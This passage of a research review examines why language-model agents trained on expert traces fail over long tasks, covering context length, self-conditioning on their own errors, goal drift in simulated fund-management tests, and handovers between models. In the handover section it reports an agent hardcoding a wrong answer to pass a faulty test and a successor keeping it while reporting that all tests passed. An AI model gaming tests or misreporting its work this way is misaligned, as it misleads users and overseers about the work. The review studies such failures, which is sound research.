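These runs were a little under a fifth of the 32-billion-parameter student's failures. They almost disappeared with training for the 4-billion-parameter student, which failed to submit a patch on 11 of 466 tasks (2.4%) after SFT. The percentages given for those 11 runs can't be right, because one run would be 9% of them, not 1.1%. The first table is safer to rely on.

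The percentages in the first table also need careful interpretation because they are shares of a changing total. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student often gave up without submitting. The published rates imply that it submitted about 142 wrong solutions before SFT and 194 afterwards, even though it also solved about twice as many tasks. SFT taught it to finish, but many of the additional runs it finished ended in a wrong answer. The capability view easily explains this, since learning to submit a patch is much simpler than learning to find the right one.

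But a label describes how a run ended, and the cause of the failure may lie much earlier. If the student edits the old copy of the date file, sees the crash persist, moves to the right file and then writes a fix based on its mistaken first diagnosis, a judge would probably call the result a wrong solution. GPT-5 could hardly have labeled such a run differently, because Lauffer and colleagues showed it only the last 20 turns. The cause is just as unclear when a student loops. It may be repeating itself because it can't find the fault, or its repetitions may have filled its context and kept it from finding the fault.

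The categories also depend on the judge. GPT-5 attributed under 5% of failed patches to the wrong file and Claude Opus 4.7 about 20%, but the student models, the agent software and the lists of categories all differed. Lauffer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's labels agreed with human ones 87% of the time. That figure comes from other runs and doesn't measure whether judges can trace a failure to its first cause.

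### Small students and strong experts

If student models lack capability, it matters whether expert traces can supply it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early and influential warning, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but more targeted tests showed that they had picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its knowledge.

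In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 problems, using either long, reflective reasoning or short reasoning. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0% after training on long reasoning and 34.2% after training on short reasoning, while a student with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0% after long and 59.3% after short. The choice between a large and a small teacher mattered less. The smallest student did 3.5 points worse with the large teacher, and the difference had disappeared by 3 billion parameters. A small model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long reasoning, so small students seem to struggle partly because they lack knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong teacher's traces may be too long,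 too complex or too different in style for a small student.

These students answered single questions without using tools, so drift over many turns of interaction can't explain the result. But the experiment has a serious weakness. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated it in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and added the students' scores from before fine-tuning. In most cases, fine-tuning had made the students worse, so Li, Yue and colleagues had mostly compared how much fine-tuning had harmed them. Li, Yue and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the hard problems that only the stronger teacher could show the student how to solve.

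Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks on which students had more to learn, and used all of each teacher's correct solutions. When they compared large and small teachers, the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped. When they compared long and short reasoning, this was true on only 2 of 10 tasks. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well or better. Much of that benefit came from more correct examples, and little from better reasoning in each one. A large gap between student and expert thus makes imitation less efficient, but it is usually not a reason to prefer a weak expert.

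### Why capability and drift interact

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and is better at recovering from them. In the recovery model contrasted with LeCun's formula, an agent's chance of being on track late in a long task is $r/(r+e)$, which depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate $r$ to the error rate $e$.

| | Recovers 5% of the time per step | Recovers 10% of the time per step |
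|---|---|---|
| Errs on 2% of steps | 71% | 83% |
| Errs on 1% of steps | 83% | 91% |

Halving an agent's errors helps exactly as much as doubling its recoveries, so the two are hard to separate by their effect on success. If a larger student goes from 71% to 91%, a researcher can't tell from the success rates alone how much of the gain came from knowing more and how much from coping better with its own mistakes. Corrective training has the same problem, because when an expert gives the right answer in a state the student reached, the student may learn a missing skill as well as how to recover.

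General capability doesn't guarantee recovery, however, as Kimi-K3's desktop runs showed. Ganz and colleagues also reversed their handover, so that the stronger model continued the weaker one's work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of these tasks alone, but only 67.5% when it inherited the weaker model's files and history. With only the files it solved 79.7%, so about three quarters of the loss came from the history. Claude lost 10 points in total, about a third of them because of the history. Even a student as capable as its expert could therefore do worse after a bad start, partly because of the text it had already written.

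## The view that agents use long contexts poorly

Perhaps agents use long histories badly, and would fail as often if the expert had written the whole history. By the sixtieth turn of a repair task, the history may contain tens of thousands of tokens of file listings, test output and the agent's own reasoning. In the date example, the error message naming the right file arrived early, and every later turn pushes it further back. Some failed runs fill their context, but the claim here is about runs that fail with plenty of room left.

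If this view is right, training the student on its own states would miss the main problem, and shortening the history would help more.

### Length with everything else fixed

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a model can fail to use information in a long context even when it can retrieve it. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems, and checked separately whether the model could still recite both word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

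The filler essays might distract a model, so the researchers also masked them. The model could then attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short problem, but these were further apart.

| Accuracy | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
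| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short functions | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

With masking, only the positions of the words can explain the drop. Du and colleagues connect the drop to a bias in training, where some positions are much more common than others. That would also be a distribution shift, but the student's mistakes would not cause it, because an expert's history of the same length would have the same positions.

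Both models are small and old, and larger ones did better. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its reported figures are identical on two unrelated tasks, so they may contain a copying error.

Irrelevant text can also make newer models, which reason at length before answering, stop reasoning sooner. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and its average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. To find out why, they deleted the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by another model, Qwen3-32B, and had it write them again. It ended its reasoning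 within those tokens 21% of the time without irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it, when it also wrote "Wait" about half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text alone made the model less likely to check its work.

In an agent, this would make recovery from a mistake less likely, even if it didn't make mistakes more common. The result could easily look like drift, because mistakes late in a run would tend to stay uncorrected.

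Rodionov and colleagues also tested whether training could remove the effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples, most of them with irrelevant text added. Afterward, adding 32,000 irrelevant tokens barely shortened the model's reasoning but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. When the irrelevant text took the form of earlier conversation, the loss grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. Stopping early therefore looks like a gap in training that more varied examples can fill, but the loss of accuracy seems to have another cause as well.

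### Length in agents' work

Agents also do much worse when their environment contains more text. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 office and data tasks, keeping the instructions fixed and varying how much information the environment held. As that information grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

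These figures overstate the effect of length, because a bigger environment also means more work. In one failed run, an agent had to find every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In a catalogue of 50 products, the same search would have covered every product. At the largest size, the material also exceeded the 200,000 tokens that Claude could hold, so the software cut off the oldest part of the agent's history.

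*ProgramDistill* (2026) tries to separate the effect of prompt length from that of difficulty in programming tasks that require several interdependent repairs. From the shallowest tasks to the deepest, the average success rate of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Most of that growth came in the first half of the depth range, but success kept falling in the second half. Among runs with similar prompt sizes, deeper tasks were still harder. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better (correlation 0.11). *AgentLongBench* (2026) likewise concludes that its agents' failures "are not explained by context length alone", and reports that they had particular trouble tracking facts that change over many steps.

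The handover experiments of Ganz and colleagues are better evidence against length as the main cause. The weaker model did better when it inherited the stronger model's history, and the stronger model did worse when it inherited the weaker model's. If length were the main problem, both should have done worse.

### Conversations that go wrong early

Short conversations can go wrong in a similar way. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took instructions that models handle well and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The user first asks only how much profit he made, then supplies the other facts in later turns.

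Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% on average when the facts arrived gradually instead of in one instruction. On mathematics, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. It scored 89.7% when the same reworded facts came in a single message, so the rewording did little harm. Length can't be the cause either, since most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens and the drop appeared even in conversations with two turns.

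The models hadn't lost much ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The researchers found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a complete answer too early, and then relied on that answer when new facts arrived.

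Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the models are as capable as before and fail because they misunderstand what the user wants. This is plausible for the early turns, when the user has said very little, but it explains one of Laban and colleagues' results less well. When they added a final message that restated every requirement and told the model its earlier answers were wrong, performance improved but stayed below the level with a single complete message. By then the model had all the requirements, and the main difference was that its context also contained the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers.

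An agent given a vague bug report is in a similar position, because it has to act before it knows where the bug is. If it states at turn 2 that the bug is in the old copy of the date file, later evidence has to outweigh that statement.

### Rewriting the model's own history

In all these conversations, the model made its errors while handling new facts and changing demands. Sinha and colleagues removed both in the running-sum task. The prompt lists 100 words with values from −99 to 99, and at each turn the model gets one word and adds its value to the total. This requires neither a plan nor outside knowledge. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error doesn't automatically count against every later turn.

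They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Write $a_t(q)$ for accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $q$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The fall since the first turn splits into two parts:

$$a_1 - a_{100}(q) = \big[a_1 - a_{100}(0)\big] + \big[a_{100}(0) - a_{100}(q)\big].$$

The first bracket compares turn 1 with turn 100 after an error-free history, so it measures the effect of length. The second compares two histories with the same number of turns, one error-free and one with errors. It measures self-conditioning, an agent's tendency to err more when its context contains its own earlier errors.

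Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters showed both an effect of length and self-conditioning. Even with an error-free history, their accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers in the history. The effect of length was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors.

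This is compounding error in the proper sense. As a rough model, suppose the error rate at each turn is $e_0 + kq$, where $e_0$ is the rate after a clean history and $k$ is the strength of self-conditioning. If $k$ is below 1, the rate eventually settles at $e_0/(1-k)$. A 2% rate would rise to 4% with $k = 0.5$ and to 10% with $k = 0.8$. Because the rate settles, the number of errors eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps, not with its square.

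By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models more to complete the task than to continue the text. They also note that the software deletes old reasoning from the history, and that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Presumably the models recalculated the total from the listed words. If so, they ignored their earlier errors without learning to handle them. That works when all the inputs are still in the context, but an agent that has edited five files can't ignore those edits.

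Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't help in the same way, as they still self-conditioned when the history contained written-out working. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, also lost about as much performance as the others when facts arrived gradually. Thinking seems to help much more when a model can start the calculation afresh than when it has to revise an earlier answer.

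Other studies find that being good at a problem only partly protects a model from earlier errors in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) ran models 50 times on each problem, with and without such errors. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between accuracy with and without errors was 0.30 when the context held two of the model's own errors. With ten, it was about zero, so the model's usual accuracy on a problem no longer predicted how well it would do. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on different problems, the correlation was still 0.73 after two errors.

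To see whether real agents behave this way, Sinha and colleagues read published annotations of failed runs. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent may also do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

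### Counters, sums and duplicates

A single accuracy score can hide which part of a task is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored these parts separately over 20 runs.

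The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding did not clearly rise. The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But some of the later duplicates were harder, because a record can repeat one from 300 steps earlier only after step 300. Among duplicates 5 or 40 steps apart, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. False alarms rose from 1 to 39, perhaps because the model had more codes to confuse. Much of the apparent failure to use long contexts may therefore come from having more to remember.

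Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, mistakes in recognising duplicates still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. A repeat on another machine gave similar numbers, though five errors are very few to rely on.

Irrelevant text also broke the counter, which failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of such text before each record. The blocks made the prompt at step 100 only about 14% longer, so total length can hardly be the reason. The content or position of the text must have mattered.

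Serval also added 10 to a single count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Every later answer was wrong, but each followed correctly from the one before, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would count no further errors. One mistake can thus spoil the rest of a run without making the model more likely to make new ones. An agent that records a false diagnosis in its notes could fail in the same way, by taking sensible steps based on that diagnosis.

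### Is self-conditioning covariate shift?

Self-conditioning looks like what the drift view predicts, because the student's mistakes change its state and the student then does worse. But covariate shift requires the right answer in each state to stay the same, and whether it does here depends on which training is being considered.

In pretraining, the right prediction after a page of bad arithmetic is whatever its author wrote next, which was often more bad arithmetic, but a user wants the correct sum. A model that continues the errors may have seen many such pages and may be correctly predicting an error-prone author, as in the earlier example of careful and careless authors. This isn't covariate shift relative to pretraining, because the desired answer has changed rather than the input. It is covariate shift relative to SFT on clean expert traces, which contain no such histories and so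 never teach the student to respond to them differently.

The effect of model size favours the explanation that the model is imitating an error-prone author over the explanation that it is in an unfamiliar state. Larger models usually generalise better, so they should handle unfamiliar states better. But they may also be better at picking up the signs of a careless author when predicting what comes next. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, describing the drift as "toward a personality that makes errors".

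Some evidence fits this explanation less well. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and looked only at cases where the model had explicitly judged the draft to be wrong. If errors do harm by making the writer look careless, the harm should disappear once the writer has caught the error. It partly disappeared in Nvidia's Nemotron models, but GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse than it did without a draft. Models may also tend to stay consistent with their earlier output, whether or not it was wrong. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) planted a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and found that it shifted the model's answer to a different question.

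Another possibility is that the model treats the false totals as examples of what the user wants. It learns the task partly from worked examples in the prompt, so it may take a history full of wrong sums as evidence that the task isn't ordinary addition. This would be a sensible inference from misleading examples, and it wouldn't involve a careless author.

Testing models on a history that is strange but correct would help separate these explanations. For instance, researchers could write the earlier totals in Roman numerals while keeping them all correct. If accuracy fell about as much as it does after wrong totals, unfamiliarity would be a good explanation. If accuracy barely fell, the errors would matter more than unfamiliarity.

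None of these experiments trained a student on expert traces for the task. Sinha and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models and say that fine-tuning might change their results. Training on clean traces could weaken or strengthen self-conditioning, and repeating the rewritten-history test before and after fine-tuning on perfect running sums would show which. The running-sum task also gives the model no feedback, unlike software repair.

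### What each explanation recommends

If length is the problem, developers should keep the context short. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With 26,250 tokens of input, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Zeng and colleagues let agents call their tools from a program that returned only the final result. In environments of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, though part of the gain may have come from the program reliably fetching every page of results.

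If the model's own errors are the problem, they should be removed from the context even when it is short. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which deleting all of a model's earlier replies sometimes did not reduce quality. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running sum, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. This suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything needed from earlier turns, but a repair agent that no longer has a record of its edit to the old date file may leave that edit in the patch.

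Success with a shorter history can't show which explanation is right, because deleting old turns removes both length and errors. A fairer comparison would replace the wrong turns with correct ones of the same length. Serval's reminders come close to that comparison. The software inserted the correct count before every record, which made the prompt slightly longer, and the counter failed in none of 20 runs despite the irrelevant blocks. It failed in 15 without the reminder and in 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less effective. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the right count and 4 recovered but later went wrong again. The correct counts came from outside the model, and a real agent would need a similarly reliable source, such as a program that lists which files have changed.

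The student may never have learned what to do after its own mistakes, either because the states are unfamiliar or because pretraining taught it to expect more errors. In both cases, the remedy is to train it on histories that contain its mistakes, with correct next actions. DAgger's data have this form, so an improvement from DAgger would not show which cause was responsible.

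## The view that agents lose track of the goal

A long history can also make an agent lose track of what the user asked for, even when it handles each step well. Suppose the user who reported the date bug asked for a fix that leaves every other function alone. By turn 40 the student has written a reasonable patch, but an old test still fails. The student edits a shared helper function, the test passes, and it submits the patch. Each step was a competent way to make the tests pass, but editing the helper went against the user's request.

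Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective, and it covers failures with quite different causes. An agent may forget an instruction, meaning that the instruction is still in its context but no longer affects its actions. It may keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful, for example by polishing a script that reproduces a crash after it has fixed the bug. Or it may adopt a different objective suggested by the context, such as modernising a whole module after reading a complaint about old code in the file's comments. A reminder should fix plain forgetting, but an agent that has adopted another objective may read the reminder and continue anyway.

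*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of forgetting. An airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the agent's own lookup showed a regular member. The agent then paid compensation based on the customer's claim.

Some agents also find out what a task requires and then don't do it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents in simulated retail customer service made at least 88% of the necessary lookups, however long the task. But in 42% of the episodes that required a change to a record, the basic agent finished without making any of the required changes. Adding a memory system cut this to 16%. The basic agent seems to have lost track of the goal, although the figures would be the same if it had wrongly decided that the shop's rules forbade the change.

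### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test of goal drift in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) gives it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step is one trading quarter. The agent receives news articles and emails from stakeholders that contain arguments for the other goal but no direct orders to switch.

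Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal, and $\phi_b$ the same share in a baseline run without pressure. The drift score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80% according to its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

After 30 quarters, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. But the prompt had not told them to disregard emissions, and a fund manager who listens to stakeholders has not obviously lost track of the goal. When the researchers added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions, most of the drift disappeared. Much of it therefore probably came from how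 the models interpreted a vague instruction.

A second experiment tested whether agents keep pursuing a subgoal after it has served its purpose. The agent had to make profits until the fund met a set target, then return to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. All four models were worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones. When Arike and colleagues added pressure to this experiment and asked the agents afterwards what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with its assignment, so it seems to have adopted that goal rather than merely neglected to sell.

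To find the cause, they replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply for nearly all models, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense sentences, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

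The nonsense test gives this view less support than it seems to. An agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any competing goal. A history full of nonsense is also about as unlike the expert traces as a history can be, so covariate shift predicts the same result.

### Continuing another model's run

If a bad history is enough to cause drift, a model that keeps to the goal in its own runs should drift when it continues a run that has already drifted. Arike and colleagues found hints of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's. But most of these differences were not statistically significant, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini with either history.

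In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. On their own, they all kept to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

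A bad history can thus make a model drop a goal it would otherwise keep. However, every model inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so some of the result may be specific to that run. A fairer control would be an equally long GPT-4o mini run that had kept to its goal.

The score also combines the agent's own choices with the holdings it inherited, because Menon and colleagues measured what the fund held at each step. Suppose an agent inherits $10 million in the wrong stocks, then puts $1 million a quarter into the right ones and sells nothing. After ten quarters, half the fund is still in the wrong stocks, for a score of 0.5, although the agent made no wrong purchase. Most models behaved roughly like this when they took over a run with a change of goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when told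 explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, but only partially otherwise.

In another test, each model first pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. The models had written the history themselves, and it had been correct when they wrote it. A consistent pattern of past behaviour can therefore outweigh the stated goal even when the history contains no errors and no text from a weaker model.

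How much a bad history matters also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues had models order emergency-room patients by insurance status, under pressure to order them by medical need. When models took over GPT-4o mini's drifted run, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. An agent can also correct a queue in one step, whereas correcting a fund requires it to deliberately sell the wrong stocks.

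Software agents also inherit bad choices. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) gives current models coding sessions in which an earlier model has already cheated. In one session, Kimi K3 had added a line that returns a wrong answer for one input in order to pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line. In a similar task, Claude restored a test that the earlier model had altered, while Astra left it altered. Claude had noticed the faulty test in the first case, so forgetting can't explain why it kept the line. Passing the tests seems to have taken priority over writing correct code.

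### What exactly does the history pass on?

In the handover experiments of Ganz and colleagues, the stronger model did worse when it inherited a weaker model's history, and the 95% confidence interval of the effect excluded zero for both the GPT and Claude pairs. The researchers also tried replacing the history with a summary, which removes most of the length and the weaker model's wording but keeps its conclusions. This hardly helped the GPT pair, whose stronger model solved 68.8% of tasks with a summary by either model, 1.3 points more than with the full history and 10.9 points fewer than with the edited files alone. The weaker model's conclusions seem to have caused most of the harm, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar wording. For the Claude pair, a summary by the weaker model worked about as well as removing the history, so the finding may not generalize.

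Li and colleagues found in *AgentBaton* that a strong model taking over from a weak one generally does better when it receives the history as a log file instead of directly in its context. Presumably the strong model can then consult the log without treating it as its own reasoning.

However, inherited histories are often useful. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports that, in all nine pairings of three models, agents finished an interrupted coding task in fewer steps when they received the full record than when they saw only the code. In a test of web research by Ganz and colleagues, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8% of its advantage over the weaker one even when it took over the weaker model's search.

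The ability to continue from a bad start also differs from general ability. For its benchmark *Recovery-Bench*, the agent company Letta (2025) gave models the files and histories left by a weaker agent's failed runs. *Recovery-Bench* reports that GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on terminal tasks from a clean start but much better when recovering from another agent's failure.

### Reminders and explicit plans

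If the goal has merely lost its influence, restating it should help. Wu and colleagues ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, alongside an unchanged agent. The second model kept notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and at each step it either inserted a short reminder or added nothing. Ganz and colleagues added a single message at the handover, telling the stronger Claude model that a different model had done the earlier work and instructing the stronger model to continue solving the original task. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, cut an agent's history in a household text game to the system prompt and the last four messages, then tried either keeping the agent's plan or reminding the agent of it.

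| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to Claude Sonnet 4.5, terminal tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Reminders to Claude Opus 4.6, terminal tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| One message at the handover, software repair (Ganz and colleagues) | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| Plan kept after cutting the history (Mehta and Datta) | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Plan reminders after cutting the history (Mehta and Datta) | 22.0% | 24.7% |

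Sonnet's gain is the largest, but it amounts to 7 of 85 tasks, and some of it may come from the greater ability of the model that wrote the reminders. When the helper was only as strong as the agent, the gain shrank to two tasks. In customer-service tasks, a version of the helper that kept no notes and only commented on recent events raised Sonnet's success from 55.0% to 60.8%, almost as much as the full system's 61.2%. An untrained 27-billion-parameter helper slightly lowered the score of a larger agent. The effect evidently depends on which model writes the reminders, which it shouldn't if the agent only needed its instructions repeated.

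Mehta and Datta's agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs when it had its full history. Cutting the history made it succeed far less often, and the plan did not make up for the loss. The cut also removed the agent's record of what it had seen and done. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly re-inserting the plan changed the number solved by at most one.

They also measured how much the plan affects the model's internal activations by replaying the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote the plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second (0 means the activations point in the same direction). The plan's effect seems to fade almost at once, although by the second action both histories contain an action that already reflects the plan, so the plan itself has less to add. In a small test with Qwen3, the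 difference grew over time.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reminders help in software repair. It analyses 21,120 runs by four models. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, patch it and check the patch. Reminding agents of this plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, though it clearly improved adherence to the plan for only one, DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues say that the reminders stopped agents from pursuing irrelevant subgoals.

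A plan can also keep an agent working on a subgoal that no longer helps. The same researchers found a few tasks that models solved consistently only without a plan. With the plan, the models wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then spent the run trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug, although they may have remembered the fix from training. Models often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

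Correcting particular mistakes looks more promising than repetition. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found some behavioural drift in 78% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Verified. With live advice, the rate of drift that blocked progress fell from 40.3% to 13.7%. Some successful runs also departed from the plan, apparently with good results, so such departures are a poor measure of whether an agent has lost track of its goal.

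### Is goal drift a kind of covariate shift?

An agent could lose track of its goal even in a familiar state. If the student edits the shared helper function even when it continues the expert's own 40-turn history, unfamiliar states did not cause the mistake. If a reminder of the instruction then prevents the edit, the student had the necessary skill, but the instruction had lost its influence.

Reminding the student of the goal is a less clear test when the history is the student's own. If a reminder fixes the failure, that suggests unfamiliarity was not the whole cause, because the student acted well with the rest of the history unchanged. But the reminder also changes the state, and may make an unfamiliar history more like the opening of an expert trace, where the task has just been stated.

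The goal-drift and covariate-shift explanations overlap most in what SFT teaches. In a good expert trace, almost every earlier action serves the goal, so the rule "continue in the same way" fits the traces about as well as "do what the task asks". A student that learned the first rule would look fine on the expert's path. If it drifted, it would extend the drift, much as Qwen3-235B extended GPT-4o mini's, and the failure would be both goal drift and covariate shift.

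Researchers could separate the explanations by preparing two histories of equal length for the same task, one that kept to the goal and one that drifted. They would add either the original instruction or a neutral message of the same length to the end of each, then have the student continue. If the instruction helped equally after both histories, the student would be losing track of the goal even without drift. If it helped only after the drifted history, the student would be repeating a bad pattern from that history but could still stop when reminded. If the student still did worse after the drifted history despite the instruction, the cause would more likely be the unfamiliar situation or the damage already done to the files.

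Hardly anyone has run such tests on agents trained by SFT on expert traces. Most used general-purpose models whose developers had trained them in several other ways. The failure labels for one trace-trained student include not following instructions, but they don't show whether it had followed those instructions earlier in the run. *OPRD* (2026) trains a coding agent to avoid this kind of failure. A teacher model sees reminders about the task's constraints and particular mistakes, and the student learns to match the teacher's behaviour without seeing the reminders.

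The closest case in Liu and colleagues' study is Devstral-small, a coding model they describe as distilled. Given no plan, it still mostly followed the standard order of work. When they told it to patch the bug before reproducing it, it usually reproduced the bug first. A habit from training outweighed the instruction from the start, so the failure did not come from the instruction fading over a long run.

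## The view that agents copy the surface of the traces

Devstral-small's habit of reproducing a bug before patching it probably came from its training data. A habit learned this way can fit the training data and still be wrong. Suppose that in almost all expert traces the search tool listed the right file first. A student could then learn to open the first file listed, and the mistake would not show up in the training loss or on a benchmark of similar tasks. In the date example, the student would open the wrong file at turn 2 if the search listed the old copy first, and an expert could equally have reached that state.

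On this view, the agent learned a wrong rule from the expert's states, and any change will expose that rule, whether or not the agent causes the change. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, apply the argument to tools. As long as the tool list stays the same, an agent that chooses tools by reading their descriptions makes the same calls as one that chooses by familiar names or positions in the list.

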